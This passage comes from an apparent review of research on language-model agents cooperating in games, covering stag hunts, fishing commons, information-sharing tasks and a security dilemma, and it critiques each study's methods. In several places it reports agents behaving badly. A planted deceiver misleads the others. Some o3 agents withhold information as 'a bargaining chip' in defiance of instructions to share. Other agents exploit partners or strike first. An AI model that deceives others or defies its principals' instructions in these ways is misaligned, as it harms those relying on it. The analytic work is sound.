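In the other half of the study, all four agents were models making their own choices, and El Mir and colleagues limited which words each could see. In a ring, each agent saw its two neighbours' words but not the fourth agent's. In a star, the hub agent saw every word, while the other three saw only the hub's. The comparison was a broadcast, in which every agent saw every word. Only some groups' prompts mentioned the limits.

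| | Broadcast | Ring | Star |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All four hunt stag, agents told | 70% | 5% | 0% |
| All four hunt stag, agents not told | 100% | 100% | 80% |
| Average payoff, agents told | 7.6 | 2.4 | 2.3 |
| Average payoff, agents not told | 10.0 | 10.0 | 8.4 |

El Mir and colleagues conclude that losing information did not cause the collapse, since agents in a ring cooperated perfectly when they didn't know a word was missing. They think agents who do know start to worry about the intentions of players they can't hear.

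This may well be part of the answer, but the two sets of prompts differ in other ways. The prompt for agents who were told about the limits included a leading suggestion: "Consider what unseen players might have said. Is it safe to cooperate?" The prompt for the others left out the fact that there were four players, along with the past messages and choices of any player the agent couldn't see.

The broadcast groups show that the prompt's wording alone affects cooperation. Nothing was hidden from any of them, yet cooperation was 100% with the "not told" prompt and 70% with the other. The ordinary game without a deceiver is an even closer comparison, because its prompt differs from the "not told" broadcast prompt only in stating the number of players. Cooperation in that game was 77%, so leaving out the number seems to have raised cooperation by 23 percentage points, even though no information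 was missing.

The prompt's wording can't explain everything. The suggestion about unseen players appears to have been in the prompt for every group told about the limits, including the broadcast group, yet cooperation still fell from 70% in the broadcast group to 5% in the ring. So knowing that some messages were hidden did matter, perhaps in combination with the suggestion, which has little effect when there are no unseen players.

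It is less clear what the agents who weren't told believed. An agent in their ring saw words from two other players and a history containing only those two. It could reasonably have thought it was in a three-player game with nothing hidden, although an agent addressed as Player 4 might have worked out the truth. To an outer agent in the star, the game would have looked like one with two players. The confidence an agent needs in each of the others is only 0.55 with three players and 0.3 with two. These agents may have been unaware that there was anyone else to hear from, rather than unconcerned about a missing message.

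Agents in the two rings also seem to have seen different histories. Those who knew about the limits could apparently still see everyone's past choices, so the whole group would have seen a single hare in round 1, and Mixtral and DeepSeek rarely cooperate after seeing one. In the other ring, a hare hunted by the hidden player never appeared in the record. A small difference in round 1 could therefore have grown into a large one by round 5. Comparing only first rounds would avoid this problem. A cleaner experiment would tell every agent the number of players, show them all the full history, tell half of the groups that some words are hidden, and leave out the question about safety.

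El Mir and colleagues also put a full-time deceiver in a star whose members knew about the limits. The share of other agents hunting stag was 13% with the deceiver at the hub and 28% with it on the outside, compared with 50% when everyone could see everything. They describe this as one vulnerability making the other worse. But the star had already lowered the share to 24% without a deceiver, so a deceiver on the outside made no visible difference. Because hunting stag was futile in these games, the agents in a star benefited from their distrust, earning 2.6 and 2.2 a round in the two versions, against 1.5 in the broadcast.

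This complicates El Mir and colleagues' practical lesson that telling agents how their network is arranged can undermine coordination. Not telling agents about the limits worked well when the player they couldn't see was cooperative, but nobody tested uninformed agents with a deceiver. If the hidden player had been the deceiver, the agents would have kept losing the stag without seeing who was responsible.

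### Why confirmations never produce common knowledge

Suppose all four agents in the ring say "stag". Each knows only three of the four words, including its own, so none knows that all four said it. If an agent thinks each of its neighbours is 98% likely to hunt stag, as in the first round of the ordinary game, stag is still the better choice as long as the agent it didn't hear from is at least 31% likely to hunt it too. One missing word hardly seems enough to push the estimate below 31%. The more serious worry is that the other agents are also missing a word, and may hunt hare because of that or because they expect someone else to.

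Computer scientists have studied this kind of regress since the 1970s. According to *An Epistemic Analysis of Random Coordinated Attack* (2026), Jim Gray formalised the coordinated attack problem in 1978, and it became the first problem in distributed computing to be proved unsolvable. Two generals on separate hilltops will win if they attack together, but attacking alone will be disastrous. They can communicate only through messengers, whom the enemy may capture.

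Suppose the northern general sends "attack at dawn", and it arrives. South now knows the plan, but North doesn't know that South knows, so South sends a confirmation. When it arrives, North knows that South knows. But South can't be sure that the confirmation got through, and North might not attack without it, so North has to confirm the confirmation. Each delivery adds one more layer of "knows that the other knows", but common knowledge requires infinitely many layers, so no finite number of messages can produce it.

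Even a cleverer plan can't guarantee a joint attack. If any plan could, one of them would need the fewest delivered messages. The sender of the last message in that plan can't tell whether it arrived, and so attacks either way. The recipient must then also attack either way, or the plan would sometimes send one army out alone. The last message is therefore unnecessary, which contradicts the assumption that no plan could work with fewer. That leaves only a plan that needs no messages, but the generals began with no intention to attack.

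Halpern and Moses explained this result. In *Knowledge and common knowledge in a distributed environment*, they proved that under any plan that works, the attack must be common knowledge whenever the generals attack. They also proved, as *A computer scientist looks at game theory* recounts, that if delivery is not guaranteed, the arrival of a message can never become common knowledge.

Gray's generals insist on certainty, but *The Electronic Mail Game* (Rubinstein, 1989) showed that coordination can fail even when agents accept a small risk, as most would. Its example also applies to Artemis and Calliope, the two hunters from earlier, who each need to be 7/8 sure that the other will hunt stag before doing the same. Suppose there is a stag in the forest on half of all days, and only Artemis can tell. When there is one, her computer sends a message to Calliope's, and the two computers then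 automatically confirm each other's messages until one gets lost. Each message has a 10% chance of getting lost.

If Calliope receives nothing, there is most likely no stag, so she catches rabbits. Suppose Artemis has seen a stag but gets no confirmation. Either her message was lost (a 10% chance), or it arrived and the confirmation was lost (a 9% chance). The first is therefore 53% likely, and in that case Calliope is catching rabbits. Artemis can be at most 47% sure that Calliope will hunt stag, so she catches rabbits too. Suppose instead that Calliope has received the message but hears nothing after her confirmation. By the same calculation, it is 53% likely that Artemis never got the confirmation and is catching rabbits. The argument repeats at every step, so neither hunts stag however many messages arrive.

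The result depends on how risky it is to hunt the stag. With two players and the payoffs in El Mir's game, 47% confidence would be more than enough. Artemis could hunt whenever she saw a stag and Calliope whenever she got a message, and the chain of doubt would never start.

Coordination also depends on how the messages travel. *Coordination in an email game without "almost common knowledge"* (2003) adds a mediator who informs both players in the same way, and shows that they can then coordinate if messages fail rarely enough. In the example above, a hunter who hears from such a mediator would be 90% sure that the other has heard too, which is more than the 7/8 she needs. A single announcement to everybody can therefore make coordination possible where an endless exchange of private confirmations can't. The ring has no such announcement. *Faulty Communication* extends Rubinstein's result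 to larger groups whose members meet publicly but never all at once, which fairly describes overlapping neighbourhoods.

None of this proves that the agents in El Mir's ring were right to hunt hare. Rubinstein's hunters fail because one of them starts with information that the other lacks. El Mir's agents all knew the payoffs from the start, so hunting stag together was an equilibrium even if no agent read any messages. The theory explains how a small doubt can spread through a group, but it doesn't imply that such a doubt must exist.

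People don't behave like Rubinstein's hunters either. Lederman (2017), in *Two Paradoxes of Common Knowledge*, cites several experiments on close variants of the problem of two generals coordinating an attack by message. Many people in them take the risky action after a few messages, and Lederman argues that this can be rational. A general who has received a few confirmations can think that any sensible person would attack by now, and attack for that reason. The impossibility result assumes that the generals have common belief in each other's rationality, where a rational general never attacks without believing that the other will. Lederman sees no reason why two rational people must have this common belief.

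People can also make the opposite mistake. The experiment in *The Curse of Shared Knowledge* (2020) suggests that a few layers of shared knowledge are enough to make people try to coordinate as if they had common knowledge, in a game where the difference matters.

Language models seem to vary on this. In the ring whose members knew about the limits, Llama hunted stag 67% of the time and Qwen 59%, against 7% for Mixtral and 8% for DeepSeek. Llama and Qwen are also the models that kept trusting a proven deceiver. Their apparently sensible, human tolerance of a gap in communication may just be the same insensitivity to bad news, which happens to help in this setting. *Who Knows Who Knows?* (Song, Hu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more direct test of whether groups of language models can form approximate common knowledge, using a task in which agents must align their beliefs about a key and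 a door.

### Lost, partial and late messages

The missing words in El Mir's ring carried little information, because nearly everyone was saying "stag" anyway. Lost messages do much more damage when the recipient needs what is in them. In *When Messages Go Wrong*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) disrupted messages between agents working together on 100 tasks, such as fixing software and running an online shop. These agents shared a goal, so trust wasn't an issue. Even so, when agents passed their work along a single chain, only 3.3% of the disrupted runs succeeded. The rate was 53% when the agent making the final decision also received the evidence by a second route. In this comparison the second route always carried an undamaged copy, so the result shows the value of a working backup. The advantage disappeared when the same fault hit every route.

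Unnoticed losses were harmless in El Mir's ring, but here they were more dangerous than losses the system noticed. When the final handoff of evidence failed to arrive at all, the system always detected the problem. When a message arrived with part of its content missing, 76% of the resulting failures gave no immediate warning. In one case, the agent assigned to verify the evidence accepted a message that lacked three required items. Telling agents that something is missing may make them suspicious, as El Mir and colleagues found, but here it would also have given them a reason to ask for it again.

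Agents that want the same thing can still cooperate when they know about a restriction. In *Sanzaru* (Li, An and Du, 2026), teams of three agents had to defuse a simulated bomb. One agent could see the bomb but not hear, another had the manual but could only gesture, and the third held the cutters but could not see. All three knew these limits. Teams of Gemini 3.8 Flash, the best model, succeeded 86% of the time. GPT-5.6 Luna solved 90% of the puzzles when a single agent had all the information, but only 41% as a team. Li and colleagues attribute about 60% of the 771 failures across all models to communication. Typically, the agents hadn't agreed on what a gesture meant, misread one, or told a fact to the wrong teammate. So a known restriction can make teams fail more often even without distrust, because agents have to work out how to get around it.

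Delay creates a different problem for agents with their own goals. In *Cooperation Breakdown in LLM Agents Under Communication Delays*, Nishimoto, Asatani and Sakata (2026) had pairs of agents play a prisoner's dilemma for 60 seconds, choosing again every second. The agents exchanged no promises. Their actions took up to 20 seconds to register and become visible to the other player, so each agent could be choosing without seeing the other's latest moves. The agents knew about the delay, and their only instruction was to maximise their own reward.

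An agent earned 5 points a second by defecting against a cooperator and 3 when both cooperated. The other player's retaliation took effect later than the defection by the length of the delay, so defecting gained about 2 extra points per second of delay before any punishment, or about 10 points with a 5-second delay and 40 with a 20-second one. With moderate delays, agents began to exploit each other, and mutual cooperation fell. One agent interpreted the lack of retaliation as its partner's patience and defected again.

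Cooperation partly recovered at delays of 15 and 20 seconds, although on this reasoning it should have kept falling as the delay grew. Nishimoto and colleagues think it recovered because slow retaliation breaks up the cycles of revenge. They had given the agents very agreeable personalities, so an agent that defected usually cooperated again soon afterwards. Their simple simulation, which combines tit-for-tat with a temptation to defect that grows with the delay, produces the same pattern. The length of the game may also contribute. At a 20-second delay, a defection and the response to it take 40 seconds to register, and the results cover only the last 20 seconds of a one-minute game. The agents also saw only the last 15 seconds of history, so by the time they were punished, they could no longer see their own defection.

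## Discussion over a shared resource

Two years before the stag hunts, which limited each agent to one word, *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) let agents talk in ordinary sentences. Its simulation, GovSim, puts five copies of a language model in charge of a resource that regrows if they leave enough of it. The fifteen models tested are long out of date, so their success rates are only of historical interest. But researchers still use the design, which was an early attempt to measure the value of free discussion to agents by taking it away.

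In the fishing version, a lake holds up to 100 tons of fish. At the start of each month, every agent privately decides how much to catch, and all the catches happen at once. A moderator, the mayor, announces what each agent caught, and the agents then discuss it in a group chat. The remaining fish double, up to 100 tons. The game lasts twelve months unless the stock falls below 5 tons, after which nobody can catch anything. Two other versions apply the same arithmetic to a shared pasture and a river that factories pollute. Each agent is instructed to maximise its own long-run income and told that it can use the chat to negotiate and persuade.

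### A few tons too many

Five agents can take 50 tons a month from a full lake indefinitely, or 10 tons each. Suppose each agent takes 11 instead. The first catch of 55 leaves 45, which grows back to 90. The second leaves 35, which grows to 70, and the third leaves 15, which grows to 30. In the fourth month the agents try to take 55 tons from a lake that holds 30, and the fish are gone. Each agent has caught 39 tons, but would have caught 120 over the year by taking 10 a month. The fish also run out in the fourth month if four agents take 10 and one takes 15.

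When the lake is full, an agent that catches an extra ton gains one ton now, but the group loses two tons next month. If the five agents share that loss equally, each loses only 0.4 tons, the same amount a contributor got back per token in the harsher public goods game. An agent that looks one month ahead should therefore overfish.

Over a longer period, an agent should hold back, provided the others do. If it tries to take the whole lake while the others take 10 tons each, it gets about 60 tons once, which is only as much as it could take sustainably in six months. If it expects the others to take all they can, it gains nothing by holding back. The rules don't specify a last month, so talk might help the agents settle on restraint, as it can in Susan and Roberto's repeated game.

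Most of the models never reached the first discussion, which comes after the first harvest. The weaker ones usually emptied the lake in that first month. The best model, GPT-4o, lasted the full year in 53% of its runs.

### Removing the discussion

Piatti and colleagues removed the discussion for the four models that had lasted the year in more than 10% of runs. They report that agents without it overused the resource by 22%, which is a difference in percentage points. Averaged over the four models and three versions of the game, the share of catches above the sustainable level nearly doubled, from about 24% to 45%.

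| Average over the three versions | Months survived, with discussion | Months survived, without | Excessive catches, with discussion | Excessive catches, without |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 9.3 | 6.1 | 11% | 48% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 6.9 | 5.6 | 21% | 56% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 6.6 | 5.9 | 16% | 41% |
| Qwen-110B | 4.5 | 5.9 | 47% | 35% |

The effect on survival is much weaker. Groups without discussion lasted about one month less on average, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.11). Of the twelve combinations of model and game, five lasted longer with discussion, five lasted longer without it, and two lasted the full year either way. The average catch per agent fell by only 4 tons out of a possible 120, which was also not significant. So discussion clearly made agents more restrained, but it is uncertain whether it preserved the resource or increased their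 catch.

When GPT-4o agents fished without discussion, nearly a third of their catches were excessive, compared with almost none when they could talk, yet the lake survived every time. Presumably some agents took too much while others took too little.

Removing the discussion may also have left the agents with less information and fewer chances to think about the lake. The mayor's report opens the chat, and after each chat the agents write down what they need to remember for their planning. Losing this matters because the models were bad at the arithmetic. Asked in isolation how much to catch, they chose a sustainable amount at most 30% of the time, averaged over the three versions. Piatti and colleagues also added a sentence to each agent's memory saying that the stock would shrink if everyone caught more than a stated amount. This lengthened survival by about four months on average. Being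 told the right number seems to have helped more than being able to talk, though the comparison is rough because it covers a different set of models.

### What the agents talked about

Piatti and colleagues had GPT-4-turbo classify every utterance. They report the share of negotiation (persuading, seeking consensus and disagreeing) as 54% in one place and 62% in another, and their breakdown by model and game averages 62%. Most of the other utterances gave information, such as facts and proposed solutions, and only about 1% were excuses or punishment. A human annotator agreed with the finer labels on 72 of 100 sampled utterances, so small differences between categories mean little.

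In most conversations the agents agreed on a limit at or below the sustainable level. Sometimes the limit was too low. In one conversation, the group had caught 49 tons, leaving 51 to grow back to 100. An agent called Kate then proposed a collective limit of 40, so that more fish could reproduce. But the lake can't hold more than 100 tons, so under her limit the group would catch 10 tons less a month and the lake would be no fuller the next month. The margin would still provide some insurance, since one agent could overfish by 10 tons without doing any damage.

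Discussion could even restrain an agent with hostile instructions. In another experiment, a newcomer prompted not to care whether any fish were left joined four GPT-4o agents after three months. All the fishing groups still lasted the year, and in one run the newcomer cut its catch after the others objected. But in the pasture and pollution versions, no group with a newcomer lasted.

### Replications and newer models

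Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*, repeated the fishing version with three runs per model. The same models passed and failed as before, and DeepSeek-V3, then new, lasted all twelve months. They also mixed strong and weak models. When one GPT-4o-mini agent joined four DeepSeek-V3 agents, it overfished in the first month but cut back after the discussion, and the lake survived. When most of the group were GPT-4o-mini agents, the lake usually collapsed before the agents could talk.

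One of their conversations shows how an honest agreement can still fail. The GPT-4o-mini agent had caught 20 tons, a DeepSeek agent proposed 10 tons each from then on, and the first agent accepted. If the other four had caught 10 tons each, 40 tons were left, which would grow to 80, enough to sustain a catch of only 8 tons per agent. Even if everyone kept the agreement, the stock would fall to 60, then to 20, and be gone in the fourth month. The DeepSeek groups avoided this by catching less when the lake was low. Groups of four GPT-4-turbo agents and one GPT-4o-mini lasted only 3.7 months on average, about what a fixed limit of 10 would produce, although something else may have caused the collapse. A safety commitment could fail in the same way if every developer kept it but the limit was too loose.

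Models from 2026 don't manage the lake reliably either. Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, tested eight models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini, in a variant where each agent needs 7 units a month to stay in the game. The five agents together need 35, and the lake can sustain 50. Groups that could talk but not pass binding laws got through the year without anyone starving in 52.5% of runs, compared with 75% for groups that could pass them. When the lake's capacity gradually shrank to 65, groups that could only talk succeeded in 5% of runs. When it shrank to 56, they never did, but a lake that small can't feed all five agents, so even perfectly coordinated agents would have needed savings from earlier months.

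Some newer agents can conserve a shared resource without communicating. Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Scene*, ran GovSim with a 2026 Qwen model and no messages between agents. The resource lasted an average of about three of the twelve months with an ordinary reasoning prompt, and about ten months with a prompt that had each agent work out whether the resource was contested and how the group should divide it. A prompt that had agents predict each other's moves helped much less. Yuan and colleagues think this is because an agent that expects the others to harvest has a reason to harvest first.

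This suggests that agents can sometimes work out a limit and a fair split without talking, which is much of what a discussion would provide. It doesn't show that discussion has become useless, because Yuan and colleagues ran no groups that could talk. Rehm's groups could always talk, and Curvo and colleagues didn't repeat the test in which discussion was removed. The direct comparison between groups with and without discussion therefore still rests on four models from 2024.

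### When helping costs nothing

Agents fishing from a shared stock have a reason to take too much. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* removes that reason and tests whether agents that can talk will then help each other.

Ten copies of one model play for 20 rounds. At the start, 100 pieces of information are divided among the agents, and a public directory lists who holds what. Each agent always has two tasks, and each task needs four particular pieces. In its turn, an agent can ask for pieces, send pieces and submit finished tasks, as often as it likes and at no cost. An agent that sends a piece also keeps it. A finished task earns $10,000 for the agent that submits it. Sending earns nothing, but every agent's prompt contains instructions to maximise the revenue of the whole group and to cooperate.

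The best policy is to ask every holder for what is missing, send whatever others ask for, and submit immediately. Each task then takes two rounds, so ten agents with two tasks each should finish about 200 tasks in 20 rounds. A program that follows this policy finished 204, and the table gives each model's output as a share of that.

| | Ordinary play | Requests automated | Replies automated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
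| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 99% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 91% | 80% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 17% | 92% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 46% | 70% | 75% |
| GPT-5-mini | 39% | 19% | 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30% | 86% | 26% |
| o3 | 17% | 15% | 95% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 6% | 30% | 14% |

More capable models did not generally cooperate less, although the paper's title suggests they do. Across the eight models, the correlation between output and a standard ranking of capability was slightly positive (0.16) and far from significant. The striking cases are individual models, above all o3. All eight models date from 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

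The o3 agents sent roughly 1,000 messages and finished 34 tasks, or about 29 messages per task. The Gemini 2.5 Pro agents finished 161 tasks with about 500 messages, or about 3 per task. By message count, the o3 team communicated more, but many of its messages didn't give anyone the information they needed.

### Unable or unwilling

Agents could score low in ordinary play because they won't help or because they are bad at the job. To tell which, the experiment automates one half of the exchange at a time. When a program truthfully answers every request, the agents only have to ask for the right pieces and submit their tasks, so a low score points to inability. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4.1-mini did badly in this setup. When a program makes all the requests, the agents mainly have to answer them, so a low score is meant to indicate unwillingness. On this second test, *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*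 classes o3, o3-mini and GPT-5-mini as models that withhold help, since all three did very well when replies were automated.

That test doesn't cleanly measure willingness to help. Both o3-mini and GPT-5-mini did much worse with automated requests than when they made their own. Relieving agents of a job shouldn't lower their output unless the program's requests overwhelmed them. With automated requests, the o3-mini agents also submitted only 61% of the tasks they had all the pieces for, compared with 95% in ordinary play. Submitting a task rewards the agent directly, so unwillingness to help others can't explain why they left those tasks unsubmitted.

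The agents' private notes give better evidence. Each agent wrote one every round, and 8,807 of them were searched for language about withholding information, using it as leverage or putting the agent's own tasks first. Such language appeared in 39% of o3's notes, 8% of GPT-5-mini's and 0.1% of o3-mini's, but in none of Gemini 2.5 Pro's or Claude Sonnet 4's. One o3 agent called a piece of information "a great bargaining chip". The case for deliberate withholding is therefore strong for o3, moderate for GPT-5-mini and weak for o3-mini.

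Bargaining makes no sense if the others send whatever anyone asks for, but every agent in an o3 group was another copy of o3. If the others will only trade, an agent that gives its information away may have nothing left to offer when it needs something. Sending information doesn't reduce an agent's payoff under the rules, but an agent that expects to haggle may see it as a loss, and ten agents that expect haggling will confirm that expectation for each other. They were still disobeying their instructions, since open sharing would have earned the group far more.

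### What helped

Three changes improved results for at least some models. One hid the other agents' revenues, in case comparison was making agents competitive. Output rose by 49% for GPT-5-mini and 29% for o3-mini, but fell by 15% for Claude Sonnet 4. This change also deleted the agents' own earlier notes and the system's public messages, so it isn't clear which deletion mattered. A second change, a $1,000 bonus for each piece sent, nearly tripled o3's output.

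The third change spelled out the best policy in the prompt. GPT-5-mini's output doubled, to 77% of the maximum, and DeepSeek-R1's rose by 78%, to 82%. The channel and the payoffs had not changed, so these agents were already able to cooperate but had lacked a definite rule for doing it. The same instruction raised o3's output by 83%. Its agents submitted 73% of the tasks they could complete, up from 45%, but they were no more helpful, answering 57% of requests compared with 60% without the instruction. They still finished less than a third of what was possible.

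## Public messages in a repeated security dilemma

In the fishing game, many groups emptied the lake before their first discussion. The timing of messages matters even more when a single hostile act ends the game. In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, Chupilkin (2026) had language models play a security dilemma, in which two sides prefer peace to war but each may strike because it fears the other will. When agents could send public messages, the share of games ending in war fell from 65% to 42.5%. But nearly all the wars began in the first period, before any agent could read a message. So it is unclear whether the agents responded to what others said or just to knowing that they could talk.

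### One attack ends the game

Two copies of the same model choose in each period whether to attack or do nothing. If either attacks, the game ends after that period. Each agent's prompt ranks the outcomes from best to worst:

1. It attacks while the other does nothing.
2. Both do nothing.
3. Both attack.
4. It does nothing while the other attacks.

Susan and Roberto's dilemma has the same ranking, with low effort in place of attack. But the baseline prompt gives no numbers, doesn't specify whether payoffs add up over the periods, and includes no instruction for the agent to maximise anything.

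These gaps affect which game the agents are playing. Suppose the four outcomes are worth 8, 7, 6 and 5, as they were for Susan and Roberto. An agent that considers only the current period is in a prisoner's dilemma, because attacking is better whatever the other agent does. But suppose agents earn a payoff every period until the game ends, and peace would last ten periods. Let p be the probability that the other agent is peaceful throughout, and assume it otherwise attacks at once. Doing nothing then earns 70p + 5(1 − p) on average, and attacking immediately earns 8p + 6(1 − p). Doing nothing is better whenever p is above 1/63, or about 2%, so an agent that adds up payoffs is in something like a stag hunt with very little risk.

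In its explanations, GPT-5 often argued that attacking avoids the worst outcome and might bring the best one. Anthropic's Sonnet tended to argue that an attack would give up repeated second-best outcomes for a single best one.

Chupilkin changed one feature of the baseline at a time. One treatment added a third agent. In another, the agents knew that the game would last exactly ten periods. Every treatment had this limit, but agents in the other treatments didn't know it. A third treatment gave the two agents a public log for messages. Each of the four models played 20 games per treatment.

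| Games ending in war | Baseline | Public messages | Three agents | Known end |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 19 of 20 | 18 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Gemini | 18 of 20 | 10 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 15 of 20 | 6 of 20 | 19 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Sonnet | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 6 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| All models | 65% | 42.5% | 81.3% | 100% |

Agents fought 18 fewer wars when they could send messages. Gemini and GPT-5 Mini account for 17 of the 18, and GPT-5 for the other. Sonnet had no wars even without messages.

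GPT-5 nevertheless used the channel most inventively. Some of its agents proposed that anyone planning to attack should announce it one period in advance, so that both sides could attack at once. But an agent that wants to attack has no reason to follow this rule, because announcing the attack would give it its third-best outcome instead of its best.

### Wars before the first message

Agents write their messages at the same time as they choose their actions, and the log shows those messages only from the next period on, so agents have no messages to read in the first period. Yet 51 of the 52 baseline wars began in that period, as did 33 of the 34 wars with messages. The drop in first-period wars, from 51 to 33, accounts for the entire fall in the number of wars.

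There were also almost no later wars for messages to prevent, because pairs that got through the first period peacefully nearly always stayed peaceful, whether or not they could read each other's messages. Only one of 29 such pairs later went to war in the baseline, and only one of 47 did with messages.

Chupilkin notes that the wars came early but still credits the messages with building trust and a shared script for cooperation. Sonnet agents celebrated "ten periods of perfect cooperation", but Sonnet was just as peaceful when nobody could read its messages. The pooled text also gives peaceful games far too much weight, because a game that lasts ten periods produces 20 explanations and one that ends immediately produces two. In the baseline, Sonnet alone wrote 400 of the roughly 670 explanations. A rise in talk of trust may therefore reflect which games lasted as well as how agents made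 their decisions.

Chupilkin describes a GPT-5 agent's announcement of an attack as a response to the other agent's cooperative proposal. This wording suggests that the program may have shown one agent's first message to the other before the other made its choice. The description of the design rules this out, so the wording is probably loose, but checking the code would resolve the doubt.

If the timing is as described, the fall has at least two possible explanations. Agents may expect talking to make peace easier to maintain later, which gives them more reason not to attack now. That would be a real effect of communication, even before any message arrives. Or the description of the public log may simply make agents think about diplomacy. The paper prints only the baseline prompt, so it is hard to judge how strongly the other prompt suggests this. In El Mir's stag hunt, leaving the number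 of players out of the prompt seemed to raise cooperation by 23 percentage points, about as much as the whole effect here.

Writing a message can't by itself explain the fall, because baseline agents also wrote one, which the program never delivered. The baseline prompt didn't tell them this, so some may have thought they were talking to someone. If so, the experiment compares a vague channel with an explicit one and could understate the effect of a channel.

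The prompt also asks for the action first, then the message, then the reasoning. The logged reasoning may therefore justify a choice the model has already written down, although a model that thinks privately before answering could have planned all three. This order should also weaken any tendency for agents to keep a promise because they made it. Charness found that messages between people were less effective when senders chose their action before writing.

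A better test would use the same description of the log in every game and change only one sentence. Some agents would be told that the other agent will read their messages from the second period on, and others would be told that nobody will read them. A third group could exchange messages before the first choice, since nearly all the wars in this game begin with that choice.

### One-sided wars and broken promises

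One agent attacked alone in 25 of the 52 baseline wars (48%) and in 27 of the 34 wars with messages (79%). Most of this increase is what we would expect when attacks become less common, but Chupilkin takes it to mean that communication is especially good at preventing mutual first strikes.

In the first period, neither agent knows what the other will choose, so the two choices should be independent. If each agent attacks with probability a, war breaks out with probability 1 − (1 − a)², and a one-sided war with probability 2a(1 − a). GPT-5 Mini went to war in 75% of baseline games, which implies that a is 50%, with one-sided wars in half of all games and mutual attacks in a quarter. With messages, its war rate was 30%, which implies that a is about 16% and that one-sided wars should be about ten times as common as mutual ones. Across all models, the same calculation predicts that 49% of wars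 would be one-sided in the baseline, almost exactly the actual figure, and 66% with messages. The actual share with messages was 79%, but the difference amounts to four or five wars and could be chance.

Mutual attacks fell from 27 to 7 and peace became more common, but one-sided wars went from 25 to 27. So about as many agents as before suffered the worst outcome, being attacked while doing nothing. Because the payoffs are only ranks, we can't add them up to say how much total welfare rose.

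Chupilkin doesn't report how many of the 41 attackers had promised restraint, but such promises could have misled a victim before an attack in at most one game. An attack in the first period ends the game before the victim can read the message sent with it, and only one war began later. A first-period attacker could still have sent a false promise, but it couldn't have gained from doing so.

Some attackers were open about what they were doing. One GPT-5 agent wrote that it was attacking now because attack was the dominant choice. Chupilkin classes 48.6% of GPT-5's messages as open arguments for dominance or pre-emption, but not all of these came from attackers. The percentages imply 72 classified messages, 35 of them in this category, and at most 25 GPT-5 agents can have attacked, so at least ten of the 35 must have come from agents that were holding back at the time.

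### A third agent and a known end

Adding a third agent raised the war rate from 65% to 81.3%. If each agent had attacked as often as it did in the two-agent baseline, the extra agent alone would have raised the rate to about 71%. Agents also seem to have become more willing to attack, which would explain the other ten points or so. Sonnet, which never attacked in the baseline, went to war in 6 of its 20 games with three agents.

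Telling agents that the game would last ten periods had the largest effect. Every game ended in war, including all of Sonnet's, and 60 of the 80 wars began in the first period. Several agents worked backwards from the last period, as in the theory of repeated games with a known end. These models seem to respond to how long the game will last, at least when the prompt states it outright, unlike GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which hardly responded to the chance of another round.

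Nobody tested public messages with three agents or with a known end. The result with messages comes from two agents with no known end, the most favourable of these settings. The untested conditions matter for safety commitments because there are more than two leading AI developers, and some may think the race ends once somebody reaches a particular capability.

### Does the content matter?

Lorè and colleagues tested whether the content of a message matters or just the presence of text. They used the four small models whose play became much steadier when they could exchange messages. They took decisions from games with messages and replaced only the latest message with text unrelated to the game. In one version, the agent read that the sky is blue, grass is green, seven is odd and squares have four sides. Another version presented the same text as a message from the partner.

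For each version, they calculated the chance that the agent would switch actions between two rounds. If it cooperates with probability p in one round and r in the next, and the choices are independent draws, this chance is p(1 − r) + (1 − p)r. An agent that cooperates with probability 0.9 in both rounds switches 18% of the time. If its probability drops from 0.9 to 0.1, it switches 82% of the time. The table shows how much each kind of text lowered this chance compared with no text. A negative number means the text made switching more likely.

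| Reduction in expected switching, in percentage points | Qwen | Falcon | Granite | Gemma |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Partner's real message | 12.9 | 4.4 | −0.8 | −0.4 |
| Irrelevant text | 7.4 | 4.8 | 2.4 | −0.6 |
| Irrelevant text presented as the partner's message | −8.2 | −0.5 | −10.9 | −6.4 |

Irrelevant text had as much effect as a real message for Falcon, and more than half as much for Qwen. But content still mattered, because all four models were less steady when their partner sent nonsense than when it sent a real message. A partner that talks about the colour of grass may seem erratic, so this version isn't a neutral control either.

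For some models, the latest message explains little of the overall effect. In full games, messages cut Granite's switching by 73.5 points, but removing only the latest message in the replay made almost no difference. The replay prompt still contained earlier messages, the agent's own messages and the history they helped create. It also contained the instructions for using the channel, which the agents without messages never saw. The replay therefore can't show the effect of those instructions, which is also the main uncertainty about the security dilemma.

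Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma rose from 58.6% to 82.1%, and average earnings rose from 2.3 to 2.7 points a round. Explicit promises to cooperate cannot explain these increases if the agents followed their instructions, which were not to disclose their choice of action or strategy.

A second test by Lorè and colleagues suggests that models respond to a message differently depending on what the partner has just done. The partner's message expressed either mutual benefit or self-interest. Gemma's expected switching was 12 points higher with the selfish message than with the friendly one after the partner had cooperated, but 24 points lower after the partner had defected. Gemma's play was therefore steadier when the message matched what the partner had just done.

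In two of the models, they also found the average difference in internal activity between reading a friendly message and reading a selfish one, and removed that component whenever the model chose an action. At one late layer of Qwen, this raised switching from 6% to 70%. Steady play seems to depend on something related to message content, but they didn't try removing a random component of the same kind, so the increase might not be specific to the one they removed.

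*When Numbers Start Talking* (2026) uses single-round games, where steadiness over time plays no part, to compare ordinary language with numbers that agents produce and random sequences that the experimenters insert. With GPT-4o, cooperation between a cooperative agent and a selfish one fell to 27% in a stag hunt when they could use ordinary language, while the more random messages had no effect. The content of the messages therefore mattered, but it made cooperation worse. Even meaningless text can have an effect, since random sequences sometimes reduced cooperation between two cooperative agents.

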